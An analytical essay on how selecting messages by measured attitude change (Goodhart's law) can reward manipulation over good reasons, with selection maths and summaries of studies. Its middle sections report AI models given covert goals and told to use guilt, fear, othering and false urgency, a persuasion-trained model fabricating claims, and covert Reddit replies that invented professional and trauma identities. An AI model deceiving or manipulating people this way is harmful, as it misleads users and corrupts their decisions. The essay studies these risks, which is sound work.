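# Goodhart's law and persuasion: what gets selected when attitude change stands in for good reasons

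## Attitude change, good reasons and four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975, and later writers have stretched it to cover almost any target that goes wrong. It ought to apply to persuasion, because campaigns, public agencies and AI developers test messages on samples of people, measure how far each message moves their stated attitudes, and keep the ones that score best. It is easy to assume that a message that moved people more also gave them better reasons.

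Suppose a health department has drafted two leaflets in favour of a new vaccine. It shows each leaflet to two hundred people and asks them before and after reading to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that they should have the vaccine. Leaflet A raises agreement by 4 points on average and leaflet B by 7, so the department prints B. B may have made the better case, as the staff would probably say. But the extra 3 points might also have come from readers who were easier to persuade, a statistic that somebody copied wrongly, or a story about one sick child that made a rare complication look common. Or B's readers may have guessed what answer the department wanted and given it. The score would be 7 in every case, so the department can't tell from the score alone which of these it selected for.

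The *goal* is what the chooser wants, here that people get good reasons. The *proxy* is what the chooser measures and tries to increase instead, here *attitude change*, the difference a message makes to a person's reported agreement or belief. *Optimization strength* is how hard the chooser pushes to increase the proxy. Picking the better of two leaflets is very weak optimization, and picking the best of ten thousand drafts is much stronger. Someone who only cares about vaccination rates, or votes, has a different goal and might be happy with B however it works. Goodhart's law is a concern for people who take the 7 as a sign that B informed its readers better.

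### What would count as a good reason

Philosophers have mostly approached this by asking what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, surveys their theories and sorts most descriptions of manipulation into three rough groups: bypassing a person's reason, trickery, and pressure. Pressure matters less for a leaflet than for a chatbot, because a leaflet cannot repeat a request or express displeasure when someone refuses.

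Robert Noggle's 1996 account is one of the trickery accounts of manipulation. Noggle argued that there are norms for mental states, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short when it is false, attention when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion when it doesn't fit the situation. The usual name for the result is a faulty mental state. The miscopied statistic leaves readers of leaflet B with a false belief. The story about the sick child can leave them with too much fear and misplaced attention, even if every sentence in it is true.

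Trickery theorists disagree about whether manipulators must themselves regard the reasons they offer as bad, and the dispute matters for message testing. Claudia Mills in 1995 and Noggle in 1996 held that they must. Others, such as Jason Hanna, hold that it is enough for the reasons to be objectively bad. The staff who miscopied the statistic believed it, so by Mills's standard they manipulated nobody, but their readers still got a bad reason. A computer program that picks the winning message has no beliefs about the reasons in it. The goal therefore needs the objective standard. In what follows, good reasons are true, relevant considerations that support the conclusion and that the person can weigh.

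This definition is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists many notions of reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential, and notes that theories of this type need to specify which one they use. The gap is probably harmless for a vaccine leaflet, but less so for arguments about immigration, because people disagree there about what is relevant.

The person must be able to weigh the reasons because influence can work without their noticing it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. Cognitive biases fit this description well, since people rarely notice them at work. Some evidence suggests, for instance, that patients choose an operation more often when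 they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The patients can weigh the number, but their choice shifts because of the wording, which they aren't weighing.

Covertness, however, is an unreliable criterion for manipulation. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes an expert in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but she still begins to doubt that she should stay childless. Klenk also points out that defining manipulation as hidden influence has an odd consequence, which is that a car salesman's appeal to pride is not manipulation if the buyer sees through it. In message testing, then, disclosure does not turn a bad reason into a good one. Readers who know that the department chose the sick child's story for its effect may be frightened anyway.

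Klenk's own proposal focuses on whoever chose the method rather than on the target. On this view, someone manipulates when they try to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals to that person any reasons there are for it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies the idea to software that shows different designs of a web page to different visitors (an A/B test) and automatically puts the winning design live. The owner of the page may only have wanted more sales. But the winner may contain a dark pattern, a design that steers visitors against their own interests, and Klenk holds that the owner then acts manipulatively through indifference alone. The health department follows almost the same procedure.

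Klenk's view doesn't work as a definition of the goal, because it describes how someone chose a text and the goal has to describe what the reader received. Under his view, keeping B because it scored 7 would be manipulation even if B were a model of honest explanation. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* includes Moti Gorin's example of a politician who argues rationally with voters only because she thinks rational argument wins elections. There may well be something wrong with this politician, but her voters still get good reasons.

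The view is more useful as a diagnosis. A procedure that measures only attitude change is indifferent to reasons by construction, and whether it produces good reasons depends entirely on how closely attitude change tracks them. Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing the message one chose with the message one would have chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and Goodhart's law is about the difference between the two.

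### How researchers measure attitude change, and why anyone would trust it

The usual experiment is simple. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked people to place their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100, had them talk with a language model for at least five exchanges, and then asked for their final stance. A control group turned over static information cards instead. From such answers one can calculate:

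attitude change = (average after − average before) with the message − (average after − average before) in the control group

The control group is there because people's answers drift even without a conversation. People reconsider the question or use the slider a little differently the second time, and random assignment should make both groups drift about equally. The meaning of the difference between the groups depends on what the control group does in the meantime. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards that also favoured one side, so their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is probably less than it would add to no reading at all.

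The result is also an average, so an effect of 5 points may mean that every reader moved by 5 points, or that one in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Those two patterns probably have different causes.

The calculation doesn't include reasons, but attitude change is still a sensible thing to measure, because good reasons do move people. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as succeeding only if a message's evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. If people scrutinise messages at all, better evidence should persuade them more often. Akbulut and colleagues also summarise two sets of experiments that suggest this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the factual richness of a chatbot's answers did more to persuade people than personalisation or a larger model did. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland persuaded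 voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. However, counting the factual claims in an answer does not show whether they are true.

Attitude change and good reasons are only loosely correlated, in both directions. A reader who is already at 95 has hardly any room to move, however good the leaflet is, and one who has heard the arguments before may be right not to move at all. People also move for bad reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a shift may come from either persuasive or manipulative cues. They count the manipulative cues separately.

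### Four varieties of failure

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed that a proxy can break under optimization by at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked these out more formally. In their set-up, every possible state of the world has a true value G and a measured value M. The chooser can act directly on M but not on G, and sets a threshold that admits only states whose M reaches it. Here the states are leaflets, G is how good a leaflet's reasons are, and M is the attitude change it produces.

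In *regressional* Goodhart, M = G + noise. Leaflets with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have benefited from noise, so the winner is expected to be worse than its score suggests. Garrabrant illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not have played as well. The noisier the measure, the larger the expected gap between score and quality. If quality and noise are independent bell curves of equal width, a leaflet that scores 6 points above average is expected to be only 3 points above average in quality.

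"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this. Garrabrant's definition covers the whole difference between proxy and goal, and the story about the sick child adds to that difference just as a lucky sample does. Anyone who picks the highest scorer also gets some of everything that raised its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since no measure is exact, but it is mild. If nothing else is wrong, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises taking the highest scorer anyway, because it still has the highest expected quality of the available options.

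That advice would fail for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. This is *extremal* Goodhart, where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme values of the proxy. In one of the models in Manheim and Garrabrant, the goal G equals the proxy M plus x up to a breakpoint a, and M plus y beyond it. If a is 10 points, x is 0 and y is −12, a leaflet that scores 9 is worth 9, but one that scores 11 is worth −1.

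Past experience gives little warning of such a break. Very high scores are rare among ordinary leaflets, so, as Garrabrant argues, the leaflets that get them can be bad without visibly weakening the correlation. The worry about persuasion is that although the more convincing of two ordinary leaflets usually has the better reasons, the most convincing text a hard search can find is a different kind of text.

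Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection among existing leaflets, but *causal* Goodhart can arise once the chooser starts rewriting them. It occurs when someone raises the proxy by means that do not affect the goal. If G causes M, or a third thing causes both, the two are correlated in the data, but raising M some other way leaves G unchanged. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In persuasion, a department might notice that its convincing leaflets contain many figures, tell its writers to include more, and get leaflets that score higher without supporting the conclusion any better.

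Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide causal Goodhart by where in the causal chain the intervention falls. According to the original post, one can recognise any failure in this family by checking whether it goes away when one only picks among existing high scorers and alters nothing. In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI. Training a model to produce persuasive text seems a reasonable place to look for one, because the trainer changes the text and does not just sort it.

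Finally, in *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goal learns what the chooser measures and arranges for high scores to serve that goal. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant model a subtler case. The chooser's metric is the chooser's goal plus a quantity X, so M_R = G_R + X. The agent's metric is the agent's goal multiplied by the same quantity, so M_A = G_A · X. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, then a high M_A does not indicate a high G_A across all possible states. But a chooser who admits only states with a high M_R mostly admits states with a high X, and among those states M_A and G_A rise together. The agent can therefore advance its goal by first selecting states with a high M_A, but only because the chooser then selects for a high M_R.

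An advertising firm that drafts leaflets for the department could be in this position if it also works for one of the vaccine's manufacturers. It knows about the scale from 0 to 100 and can submit only drafts that are likely to score well and also favour the manufacturer. The department can also create such an agent itself by paying writers per point of attitude change, a version of what economists call the cobra effect.

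Demski and Garrabrant think that the four varieties tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a choice between two leaflets should suffer from little except regressional Goodhart, and finding no problem when choosing among ten leaflets is poor evidence that none will arise with ten thousand. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the varieties also often occur together.

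### What comes along with the winner

The taxonomy describes how a proxy fails, but not what the chooser ends up with in place of good reasons. The two leaflets already suggested four possibilities.

*Chance* is the least interesting of the four failures and probably the most common. If individual readers' changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two groups of two hundred has a standard error of 2 points. Two equally good leaflets would then differ by 3 points or more about 13% of the time. In that case, leaflet B's score is too high, though nothing is wrong with the leaflet itself, and a second test on new readers will tend to lower the score towards its true value.

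A *reporting artefact* is a change in the answer without a matching change in the attitude. Readers may work out which way the leaflet leans and give the answer that seems polite, or the leaflet may change what they take "agree" to mean. A second test with new readers does not help, because they will be polite in the same way. Asking people to act on their answer helps somewhat. Akbulut and colleagues followed the final question with tasks that asked people to commit first in principle and then with money. People are less likely to act on an answer they gave only to be polite when doing so costs them money.

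With *false evidence*, the attitude really changes, but the claims that changed it are fabricated or misleading. Selecting for attitude change alone can produce many such claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model that learned only from how far it shifted a receiver's belief went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. *Bias exploitation* also changes the attitude, but it does so through a known weakness in how people reason rather than by supporting the conclusion. For example, "90% survive" and "10% die" can persuade people differently, even though both are true and equally good evidence.

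One can write the score as a rough sum, M = G + F + B + R + chance, where F is the points added by false evidence, B those added by bias exploitation and R those added by reporting artefacts. The parts surely interact, but the sum shows that regressional Goodhart favours every part that varies among the candidates, roughly in proportion to how much it varies. If careful people wrote all the drafts from the same fact sheet, F is near zero throughout, so selection can hardly favour false evidence. If half of the drafts open with a frightening story and half do not, B varies a great deal.

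Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a case like this, in which the metric depends on the goal and also on another cause that the chooser ignored. They do not assign it to a single variety. If the ignored cause behaves like the error the chooser had allowed for, it only makes regressional Goodhart worse. If its distribution is different, or its effect is nonlinear, the failure is extremal. So showing that a winning message exploits a bias would not be enough to identify the variety responsible, because one would also have to know how the exploitation varied among the losing messages.

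People who study manipulation often group false evidence with the exploitation of biases. False beliefs are one kind of faulty mental state on Noggle's account, and Akbulut and colleagues count both the exploitation of biases and the misrepresentation of information as manipulation. This grouping is reasonable for preventing harm, but it causes trouble when asking what selection rewards, because the two have different victims and different remedies. A reader who believes a false figure from a health department has not reasoned badly. People have to take most figures on trust, and Klenk thinks ordinary testimony is unlikely to be manipulation. The fault is in the figure, where a fact-checker can find it. But a fact-checker will find nothing false in "90% survive", even if the wording exploits a bias. Detecting the bias requires giving other readers the same fact in different words, such as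 "10% die", and seeing whether their answers change. An experiment in which optimization leads to fabrication is therefore not, by itself, evidence that optimization leads to the exploitation of biases.

Some messages are hard to place on either side. Suppose leaflet B lists ten true findings, each only 1.1 times as likely to turn up if the vaccine works as if it doesn't. If the findings are independent, a reader who starts at even odds should end at about 72%. If all ten restate the result of the same small trial, together they are worth no more than one alone, and the reader should stop at about 52%. Many readers would presumably go well past that. Every sentence in the leaflet is true, which counts against calling it false evidence. But if the leaflet hides the fact that there was only one trial, the readers have reasoned fairly from a misleading presentation. Telling them about the single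 trial would show whether this is what happened. Readers who then drop back to 52% had been misled, and those who stay at 72% were counting the claims without considering how much evidence each one added.

Counting claims is also a reasonable habit, since someone with ten things to say for a view usually has more support for it than someone with one. Klenk, citing Gigerenzer and Goldstein, makes a similar point that relying on recognition is rational, provided that it correlates with what one wants to know. A reader who counts claims is using a proxy for support, much as the department uses attitude change as a proxy for good reasons. If the department searches hard enough for high scores, it may well find the leaflets for which the reader's proxy fails.

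## Do manipulative tactics change attitudes? The Gemini experiments

Choosing the highest-scoring messages will select for ones that exploit biases only if exploiting biases raises scores. The story about the sick child in leaflet B is meant to frighten readers, but it might also annoy them and make them stop reading, which would lower the leaflet's score.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics influence people in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and they tested Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro.

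### Two sets of instructions

Each study covered one country and one of three domains. In public policy, participants considered a national question, such as whether British police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

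Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group talked to a version of Gemini with a covert goal, such as winning the person over to the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The second group talked to a version that also had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group read the one-sided cards. For bias exploitation, the useful comparison is between the two Gemini groups, because it shows what the tactics add to ordinary one-sided argument.

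The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones
- othering and maligning, which means attributing bad traits or unfair blame to some other group
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions that inform someone, such as the news media
- sowing doubt about someone's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
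- false urgency or scarcity

This list only partly matches bias exploitation. Guilt and conformity pressure fit better than false promises and invented deadlines, which are closer to false evidence. The list also omits framing, so the experiments don't show whether "90% survive" persuades people more than "10% die".

### How often Gemini used the tactics

A second language model read Gemini's replies in more than two thousand policy conversations and marked the manipulative tactics it found. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini only had a covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common.

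Akbulut and colleagues tested this judge against human labels. It was right on 95% of the clear examples, which outside experts had labelled. On a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. They also had experts label a few of the hard cases and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and slightly below zero between the experts and lay raters, so people apparently don't agree very well on what counts as a manipulative appeal.

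The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too wide to be the result of the judge's errors. The judge flagged just 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where Gemini's only task was to help someone decide. However, any single label from the judge is unreliable.

The difference for each participant is also smaller than it looks. At these rates, a conversation with the minimum of five replies would include about 1.5 replies with a manipulative tactic in one group and about 0.4 in the other. The instruction to manipulate therefore added roughly one manipulative reply to a conversation of that length.

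### How far people moved

Akbulut and colleagues did not compare average attitude change. They counted people who crossed a threshold. Someone who already leaned towards the model's side had a *strengthened* belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. Someone who started on the other side had a *flipped* belief if they crossed the midpoint. The counts give these shares:

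| Domain | Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both versions of Gemini clearly beat the cards. The tactics made no significant difference to strengthened or flipped beliefs in policy. In finance, they made a significant difference only to strengthened beliefs, and in health they made a significant difference to both.

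The behavioural tasks gave even less evidence that the tactics worked. In policy, for instance, participants could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a (fictitious) campaign group, and in finance they could stake real money on the portfolio they had chosen. The two Gemini groups did not differ significantly on either task in any domain. In finance, 62% of people who had met the tactics staked money, against 60% of those who had not and 52% of those who read cards. So in finance, conversation changed behaviour as well as slider ratings, but the tactics added little.

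Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more manipulative cues do not necessarily make manipulation more successful. That is fair, but it doesn't mean the tactics did nothing. Across four outcomes in each of three domains, the Gemini group with tactics came out ahead of the other Gemini group in all twelve comparisons, though in one the margin was only 175 donors to 174. The same people contributed to several of these outcomes, so this is weaker evidence than twelve separate results. Still, one would expect a more even split if the instruction were useless. The policy studies could also easily have missed a modest effect. Their data on flipped beliefs are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

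The exceptions in finance and health, where the instruction to manipulate made a difference, are hard to interpret. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because that was where they had validated the judge. They therefore don't know how much manipulation took place in finance and health. The two prompts may also have led to different amounts of fabrication, since one of them warned against it.

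Another possibility in health is that the instruction to use tactics simply made Gemini more forthcoming. Participants found it repetitive and not very helpful, perhaps because of its safety training on medical topics. When given only a covert goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The instruction raised its average rating for being knowledgeable from 2.8 to 3.3 out of 5.

The health cards themselves were unusually persuasive. The finance cards gave analysts' views, but the health cards gave invented reviews from a focus group, with lines such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!" Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reviews may have appealed to people more. If so, vivid anecdotes were changing attitudes in the control group, where nobody was counting manipulative tactics. But people probably also have weaker opinions about a supplement they have just heard of than about public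 broadcasting, and would change them more easily whatever the cards said.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people. Participants discussed purchases or personal conflicts with a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden harmful objective, or an assistant with both that objective and a set of established psychological strategies. In discussions of personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden objective, and 41.5% with the strategies added. In discussions of purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative assistant.

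The results for participants' ratings of the options were less uniform. When strategies were added, ratings shifted further towards the hidden goal in the financial scenarios but less far in the emotional ones. The strategies may not have helped more partly because people spotted them. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who encountered the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% of those who encountered the hidden objective alone.

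### Which tactics went with more change

Some of the eight tactics could work while others backfire, and an average would not show this, so Akbulut and colleagues looked at how the tactics in each policy conversation correlated with its outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others and sowing doubt were associated with more. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes but that the mechanisms need further research.

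These correlations are weak evidence about what the tactics do. Gemini's tactics varied during the conversation, partly in response to the person. It may have used guilt appeals when someone resisted, in which case guilt appeals would be correlated with small attitude changes even if they worked. Maligning could look more effective than it is, because a person who already dislikes a group might both prompt negative remarks about it and be easy to persuade. Randomly assigning tactics would separate their effects from these differences between people. One experiment came closer to this by giving political chatbots different rhetorical instructions.

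The researchers also did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. Eight tactics and four outcomes make 32 pairs, of which one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. All of the conversations were about policy, where disparaging the other side is a familiar way to argue, and there is no particular reason to expect the same tactic to help sell a product such as a sleeping tablet.

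Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to a different set of 1,035 conversations, in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice and some of the chatbots had hidden incentives. None of the scores correlated with the size of people's belief shifts. This could be because the tactics were ineffective or because the detectors were bad. Language models that predicted the shifts directly reached correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the shifts were not pure noise. Shen and colleagues also measured the size of each shift regardless of direction, so a tactic that backfired would have counted as a success.

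### Covert replies on Reddit

Nobody in these experiments selected messages for persuasiveness. Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer between November 2024 and March 2025, when they posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Users did not know they were arguing with software and had not consented to an experiment. After the moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and the researchers' preprint disappeared.

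*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, describes how they produced the replies. Language models wrote 16 candidates for each post. In one condition, the models saw only the post. In another, they also saw the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier comments. In a third, a model fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind wrote the candidates. Another language model then compared the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament, and a researcher read the winner before it was posted on the forum.

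Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The replies earned one 17% of the time without personal information, 18% with it and 9% with the fine-tuned model, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. These figures exclude posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. The fine-tuned model, which was trained on comments that had won deltas, did worst of the three, so imitating successful comments was not a reliable way to earn deltas.

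Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the replies after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They used a language model to label each reply and checked its bias labels against two human annotators, who mostly agreed with it. They found these bias triggers among others:

| Bias trigger | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Treating a vivid case as a sign of how common something is | 43.8% |
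| Judging likelihood by resemblance to a typical case | 40.5% |
| Answering an easier question in place of a hard one | 40.4% |
| Generalising from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Letting emotion replace analysis | 19.8% |
| Ignoring known base rates | 1.4% |

These percentages don't show that the replies earned deltas by exploiting biases, because Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare successful replies with unsuccessful ones. They compared the replies' use of authority and disagreement with earlier findings on human comments, but they had no such baseline for biases, so 43.8% could be normal for the forum. Their labels also describe faulty reasoning in the text, which may not be what persuaded the reader. For example, a reply can generalise from one plumber to all plumbers and still persuade someone with a sound argument two sentences later.

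It is also unclear whether the selection step favoured these triggers. Testing this would require comparing each winner with the 15 losing candidates, but Jaidka and Ahmed had only the replies that appeared on the forum. The model that judged the knockout rounds also chose replies it predicted would persuade, before any reader had reacted. If the winners are full of anecdotes, the judging model may have favoured them, or anecdotes may have been common in all the candidates.

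The replies also contained a lot of false evidence. In 42.9% of them the writer claimed an identity, such as a professional role or a history of trauma, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. A reader could reasonably give extra weight to a trauma counsellor's account of trauma, but the counsellor didn't exist. These inventions may account for some of the deltas.

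### A tactic has to raise the score

Suppose the health department has many drafts that appeal to guilt to different degrees. If guilt and scores both follow rough bell curves across the drafts, the winner will on average differ from a typical draft by

difference in guilt = i × r × s

where s is the standard deviation of guilt across the drafts, r is its correlation with the score, and i is how many standard deviations the winning score lies above average. For the best of ten drafts i is about 1.5, and for the best of ten thousand it is about 3.9. If r is −0.2, the winner of ten contains 0.3 standard deviations less guilt than a typical draft, and the winner of ten thousand almost 0.8 less. Stronger optimization only increases i, so when a tactic lowers scores a harder search removes more of it.

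No variety of Goodhart's law favours a tactic that lowers attitude-change scores. Regressional Goodhart favours the things that separate a proxy from its goal only if they raise the proxy. Extremal Goodhart concerns the highest-scoring messages, and a tactic that lowers scores will be scarce among them unless its effect reverses in large doses or odd combinations. Causal Goodhart requires the proxy to rise, so it doesn't cover a writer who adds guilt in the mistaken belief that it will persuade readers. An adversary who needs a high score would also leave the guilt out.

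A tactic that lowers scores can still be selected if it tends to appear alongside something that raises them. The formula uses the correlation between guilt appeals and scores, whatever its cause. If the department's best writers like guilt appeals, picking the highest-scoring leaflets will favour those appeals, even though the leaflets would score better without them. This stops once someone tests the same leaflet with and without the appeal.

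The correlation can also differ between audiences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw notices pointing out the model's manipulative tactics as they chatted with it. They moved 3.3 points towards the model's position on a 0–100 scale, while participants without the notices moved 15.3. The notices may also have made people distrust the model's good arguments, so the 12-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics. But it suggests that a department testing leaflets on unsuspecting readers could select a tactic that would make the leaflet less persuasive to readers who recognise it.

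## Regressional: picking the best of many tested messages

When a tactic raises scores, how much of it appears in the winning message depends on what else makes the scores differ. Suppose the health department now has a hundred drafts instead of two leaflets. It tests each draft on its own group of readers and prints the one with the largest attitude change. Nobody games the test or rewrites the drafts after seeing the scores.

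### Dividing up the winner's lead

Measure everything in points above or below the average draft, and write a draft's score as

M = G + B + N

Here G is the points that good reasons add, B is the points that exploiting biases adds (the draft's *bias leverage*), and N is *sampling noise*, the score differences due to which readers happened to see the draft. This leaves out the false evidence and reporting artefacts in the earlier sum, which behave as B does if they vary between drafts. The model also assumes that better reasons earn more points, which the department must believe if it uses the score.

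Let the three parts be independent bell curves with standard deviations g, b and n. Their variances add up, so M has variance g² + b² + n². For bell curves, the expected value of one part given the total is the total multiplied by a fixed slope, the covariance of the part with the total divided by the variance of the total. Because G is independent of B and N, its covariance with M is simply g². Therefore

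expected G, given M = M × g² / (g² + b² + n²)

The formulas for B and N are the same, with b² or n² in the numerator, so each part's expected share of the winner's lead equals its share of the variance. The expected lead is i × √(g² + b² + n²), where i is the number of standard deviations by which the winning score exceeds the average. For the best of a hundred messages, i is about 2.5. In an experiment on political chatbots discussed later, a reward model (a model trained to predict persuasiveness) chose the best of 12 replies, for which i is about 1.6.

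Suppose g is 1.0 point, b is 0.5 and n is 1.5. The variances are 1, 0.25 and 2.25, so noise makes up almost two thirds of the total. The first row of this table shows what the department gets, and the other rows change the size of the test:

| Drafts | Readers per draft | Winner's lead | Reasons | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Original number | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | Nine times as many | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
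| 100 | Unlimited | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 11 | Nine times as many | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | Original number | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

Using nine times as many readers cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third, from 1.5 to 0.5. The winner's lead shrinks, but its reasons improve because chance has less effect on which message wins. The bias also grows, from 0.3 points to 0.5. In every row, there is a quarter as much bias as reasons because the ratio is b²/g², which doesn't depend on the number of readers or drafts. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't separate points gained by frightening people from points gained by informing them.

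The row with 11 drafts needs about as many readers in total as the first row. Its winning draft has almost equally good reasons, with a tenth of the noise. A department with a fixed budget loses little by testing fewer drafts on more readers each, at least with these numbers.

Reasons and bias leverage each contribute to the lead in proportion to the square of their spread. Bias leverage varies half as much as reasons in this example, so it contributes a quarter as much. If it varied twice as much as reasons, it would contribute four times as much. That could happen on a subject where every draft makes the same familiar case and the drafts differ mainly in how alarming they are.

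However, picking the best draft selects only for features that differ between drafts. If the story about the sick child opens all hundred drafts and works equally well in each, the winner is no more frightening than a draft picked at random.

### When reasons and bias are correlated

Good writers may be good at everything, in which case drafts with better reasons also have more bias leverage. Or there may be a trade-off, since a page spent on one child's illness has less room for trial results. If the correlation between G and B is ρ, each part's covariance with the score changes by ρgb, and the ratio of bias to reasons in the winner's lead becomes

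(b² + ρgb) / (g² + ρgb)

With the original spreads and a correlation of 0.5, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the winner has about 1.6 points of extra reasons and 0.6 of extra bias. With a correlation of −0.5, the ratio is zero, because frightening drafts lose as many points from their weaker reasons as they gain from the fright. The winner then has no more bias than the average draft, and a stronger negative correlation would leave it with less.

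A trade-off does more damage when bias varies more than reasons. If the two spreads are swapped, so that g is 0.5 and b is 1.0, and the correlation is −0.8, then g² + ρgb is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, and the winner has worse reasons on average than a draft picked at random. Among these drafts, greater attitude change tends to go with worse reasons, so even picking the more persuasive of two would do harm on average. Finding out whether a real set of messages is like this requires separate measurements of reasons and bias, which a persuasion score doesn't provide.

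### The winner's curse

The 3.0 points of noise in the first example are a case of the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the best performer in a noisy test to look better than it is. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as pervasive in A/B testing, where the versions companies launch often have overestimated results.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people easily confuse. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's score minus its own true effect. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true effect of the best option in the test. *Regret* is the true effect of the best option minus that of the winner, or what the chooser loses by picking the wrong one. It follows that

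selective curse − global curse = regret

In the first example, the winning draft scores 4.7 points above average, but its true persuasiveness, which includes the effects of both reasons and bias, is only 1.7 points above average. The most persuasive draft is about 2.8 points above average. The selective curse is therefore 3.0 points (4.7 − 1.7), the global curse 1.9 (4.7 − 2.8), and the regret 1.1 (2.8 − 1.7). All three quantities depend on how persuasive a draft really is, not on why it persuades, so a draft that persuades entirely through bias can have zero regret.

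The standard correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the share of an estimated difference to keep is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. For the hundred drafts this is 1.25/3.5, or 36%, so the lead of 4.7 becomes a forecast of 1.7. The formula assumes that the true effects come from the same distribution, which is reasonable for a hundred drafts of one leaflet but less so for a mixture of leaflets, phone calls and posters.

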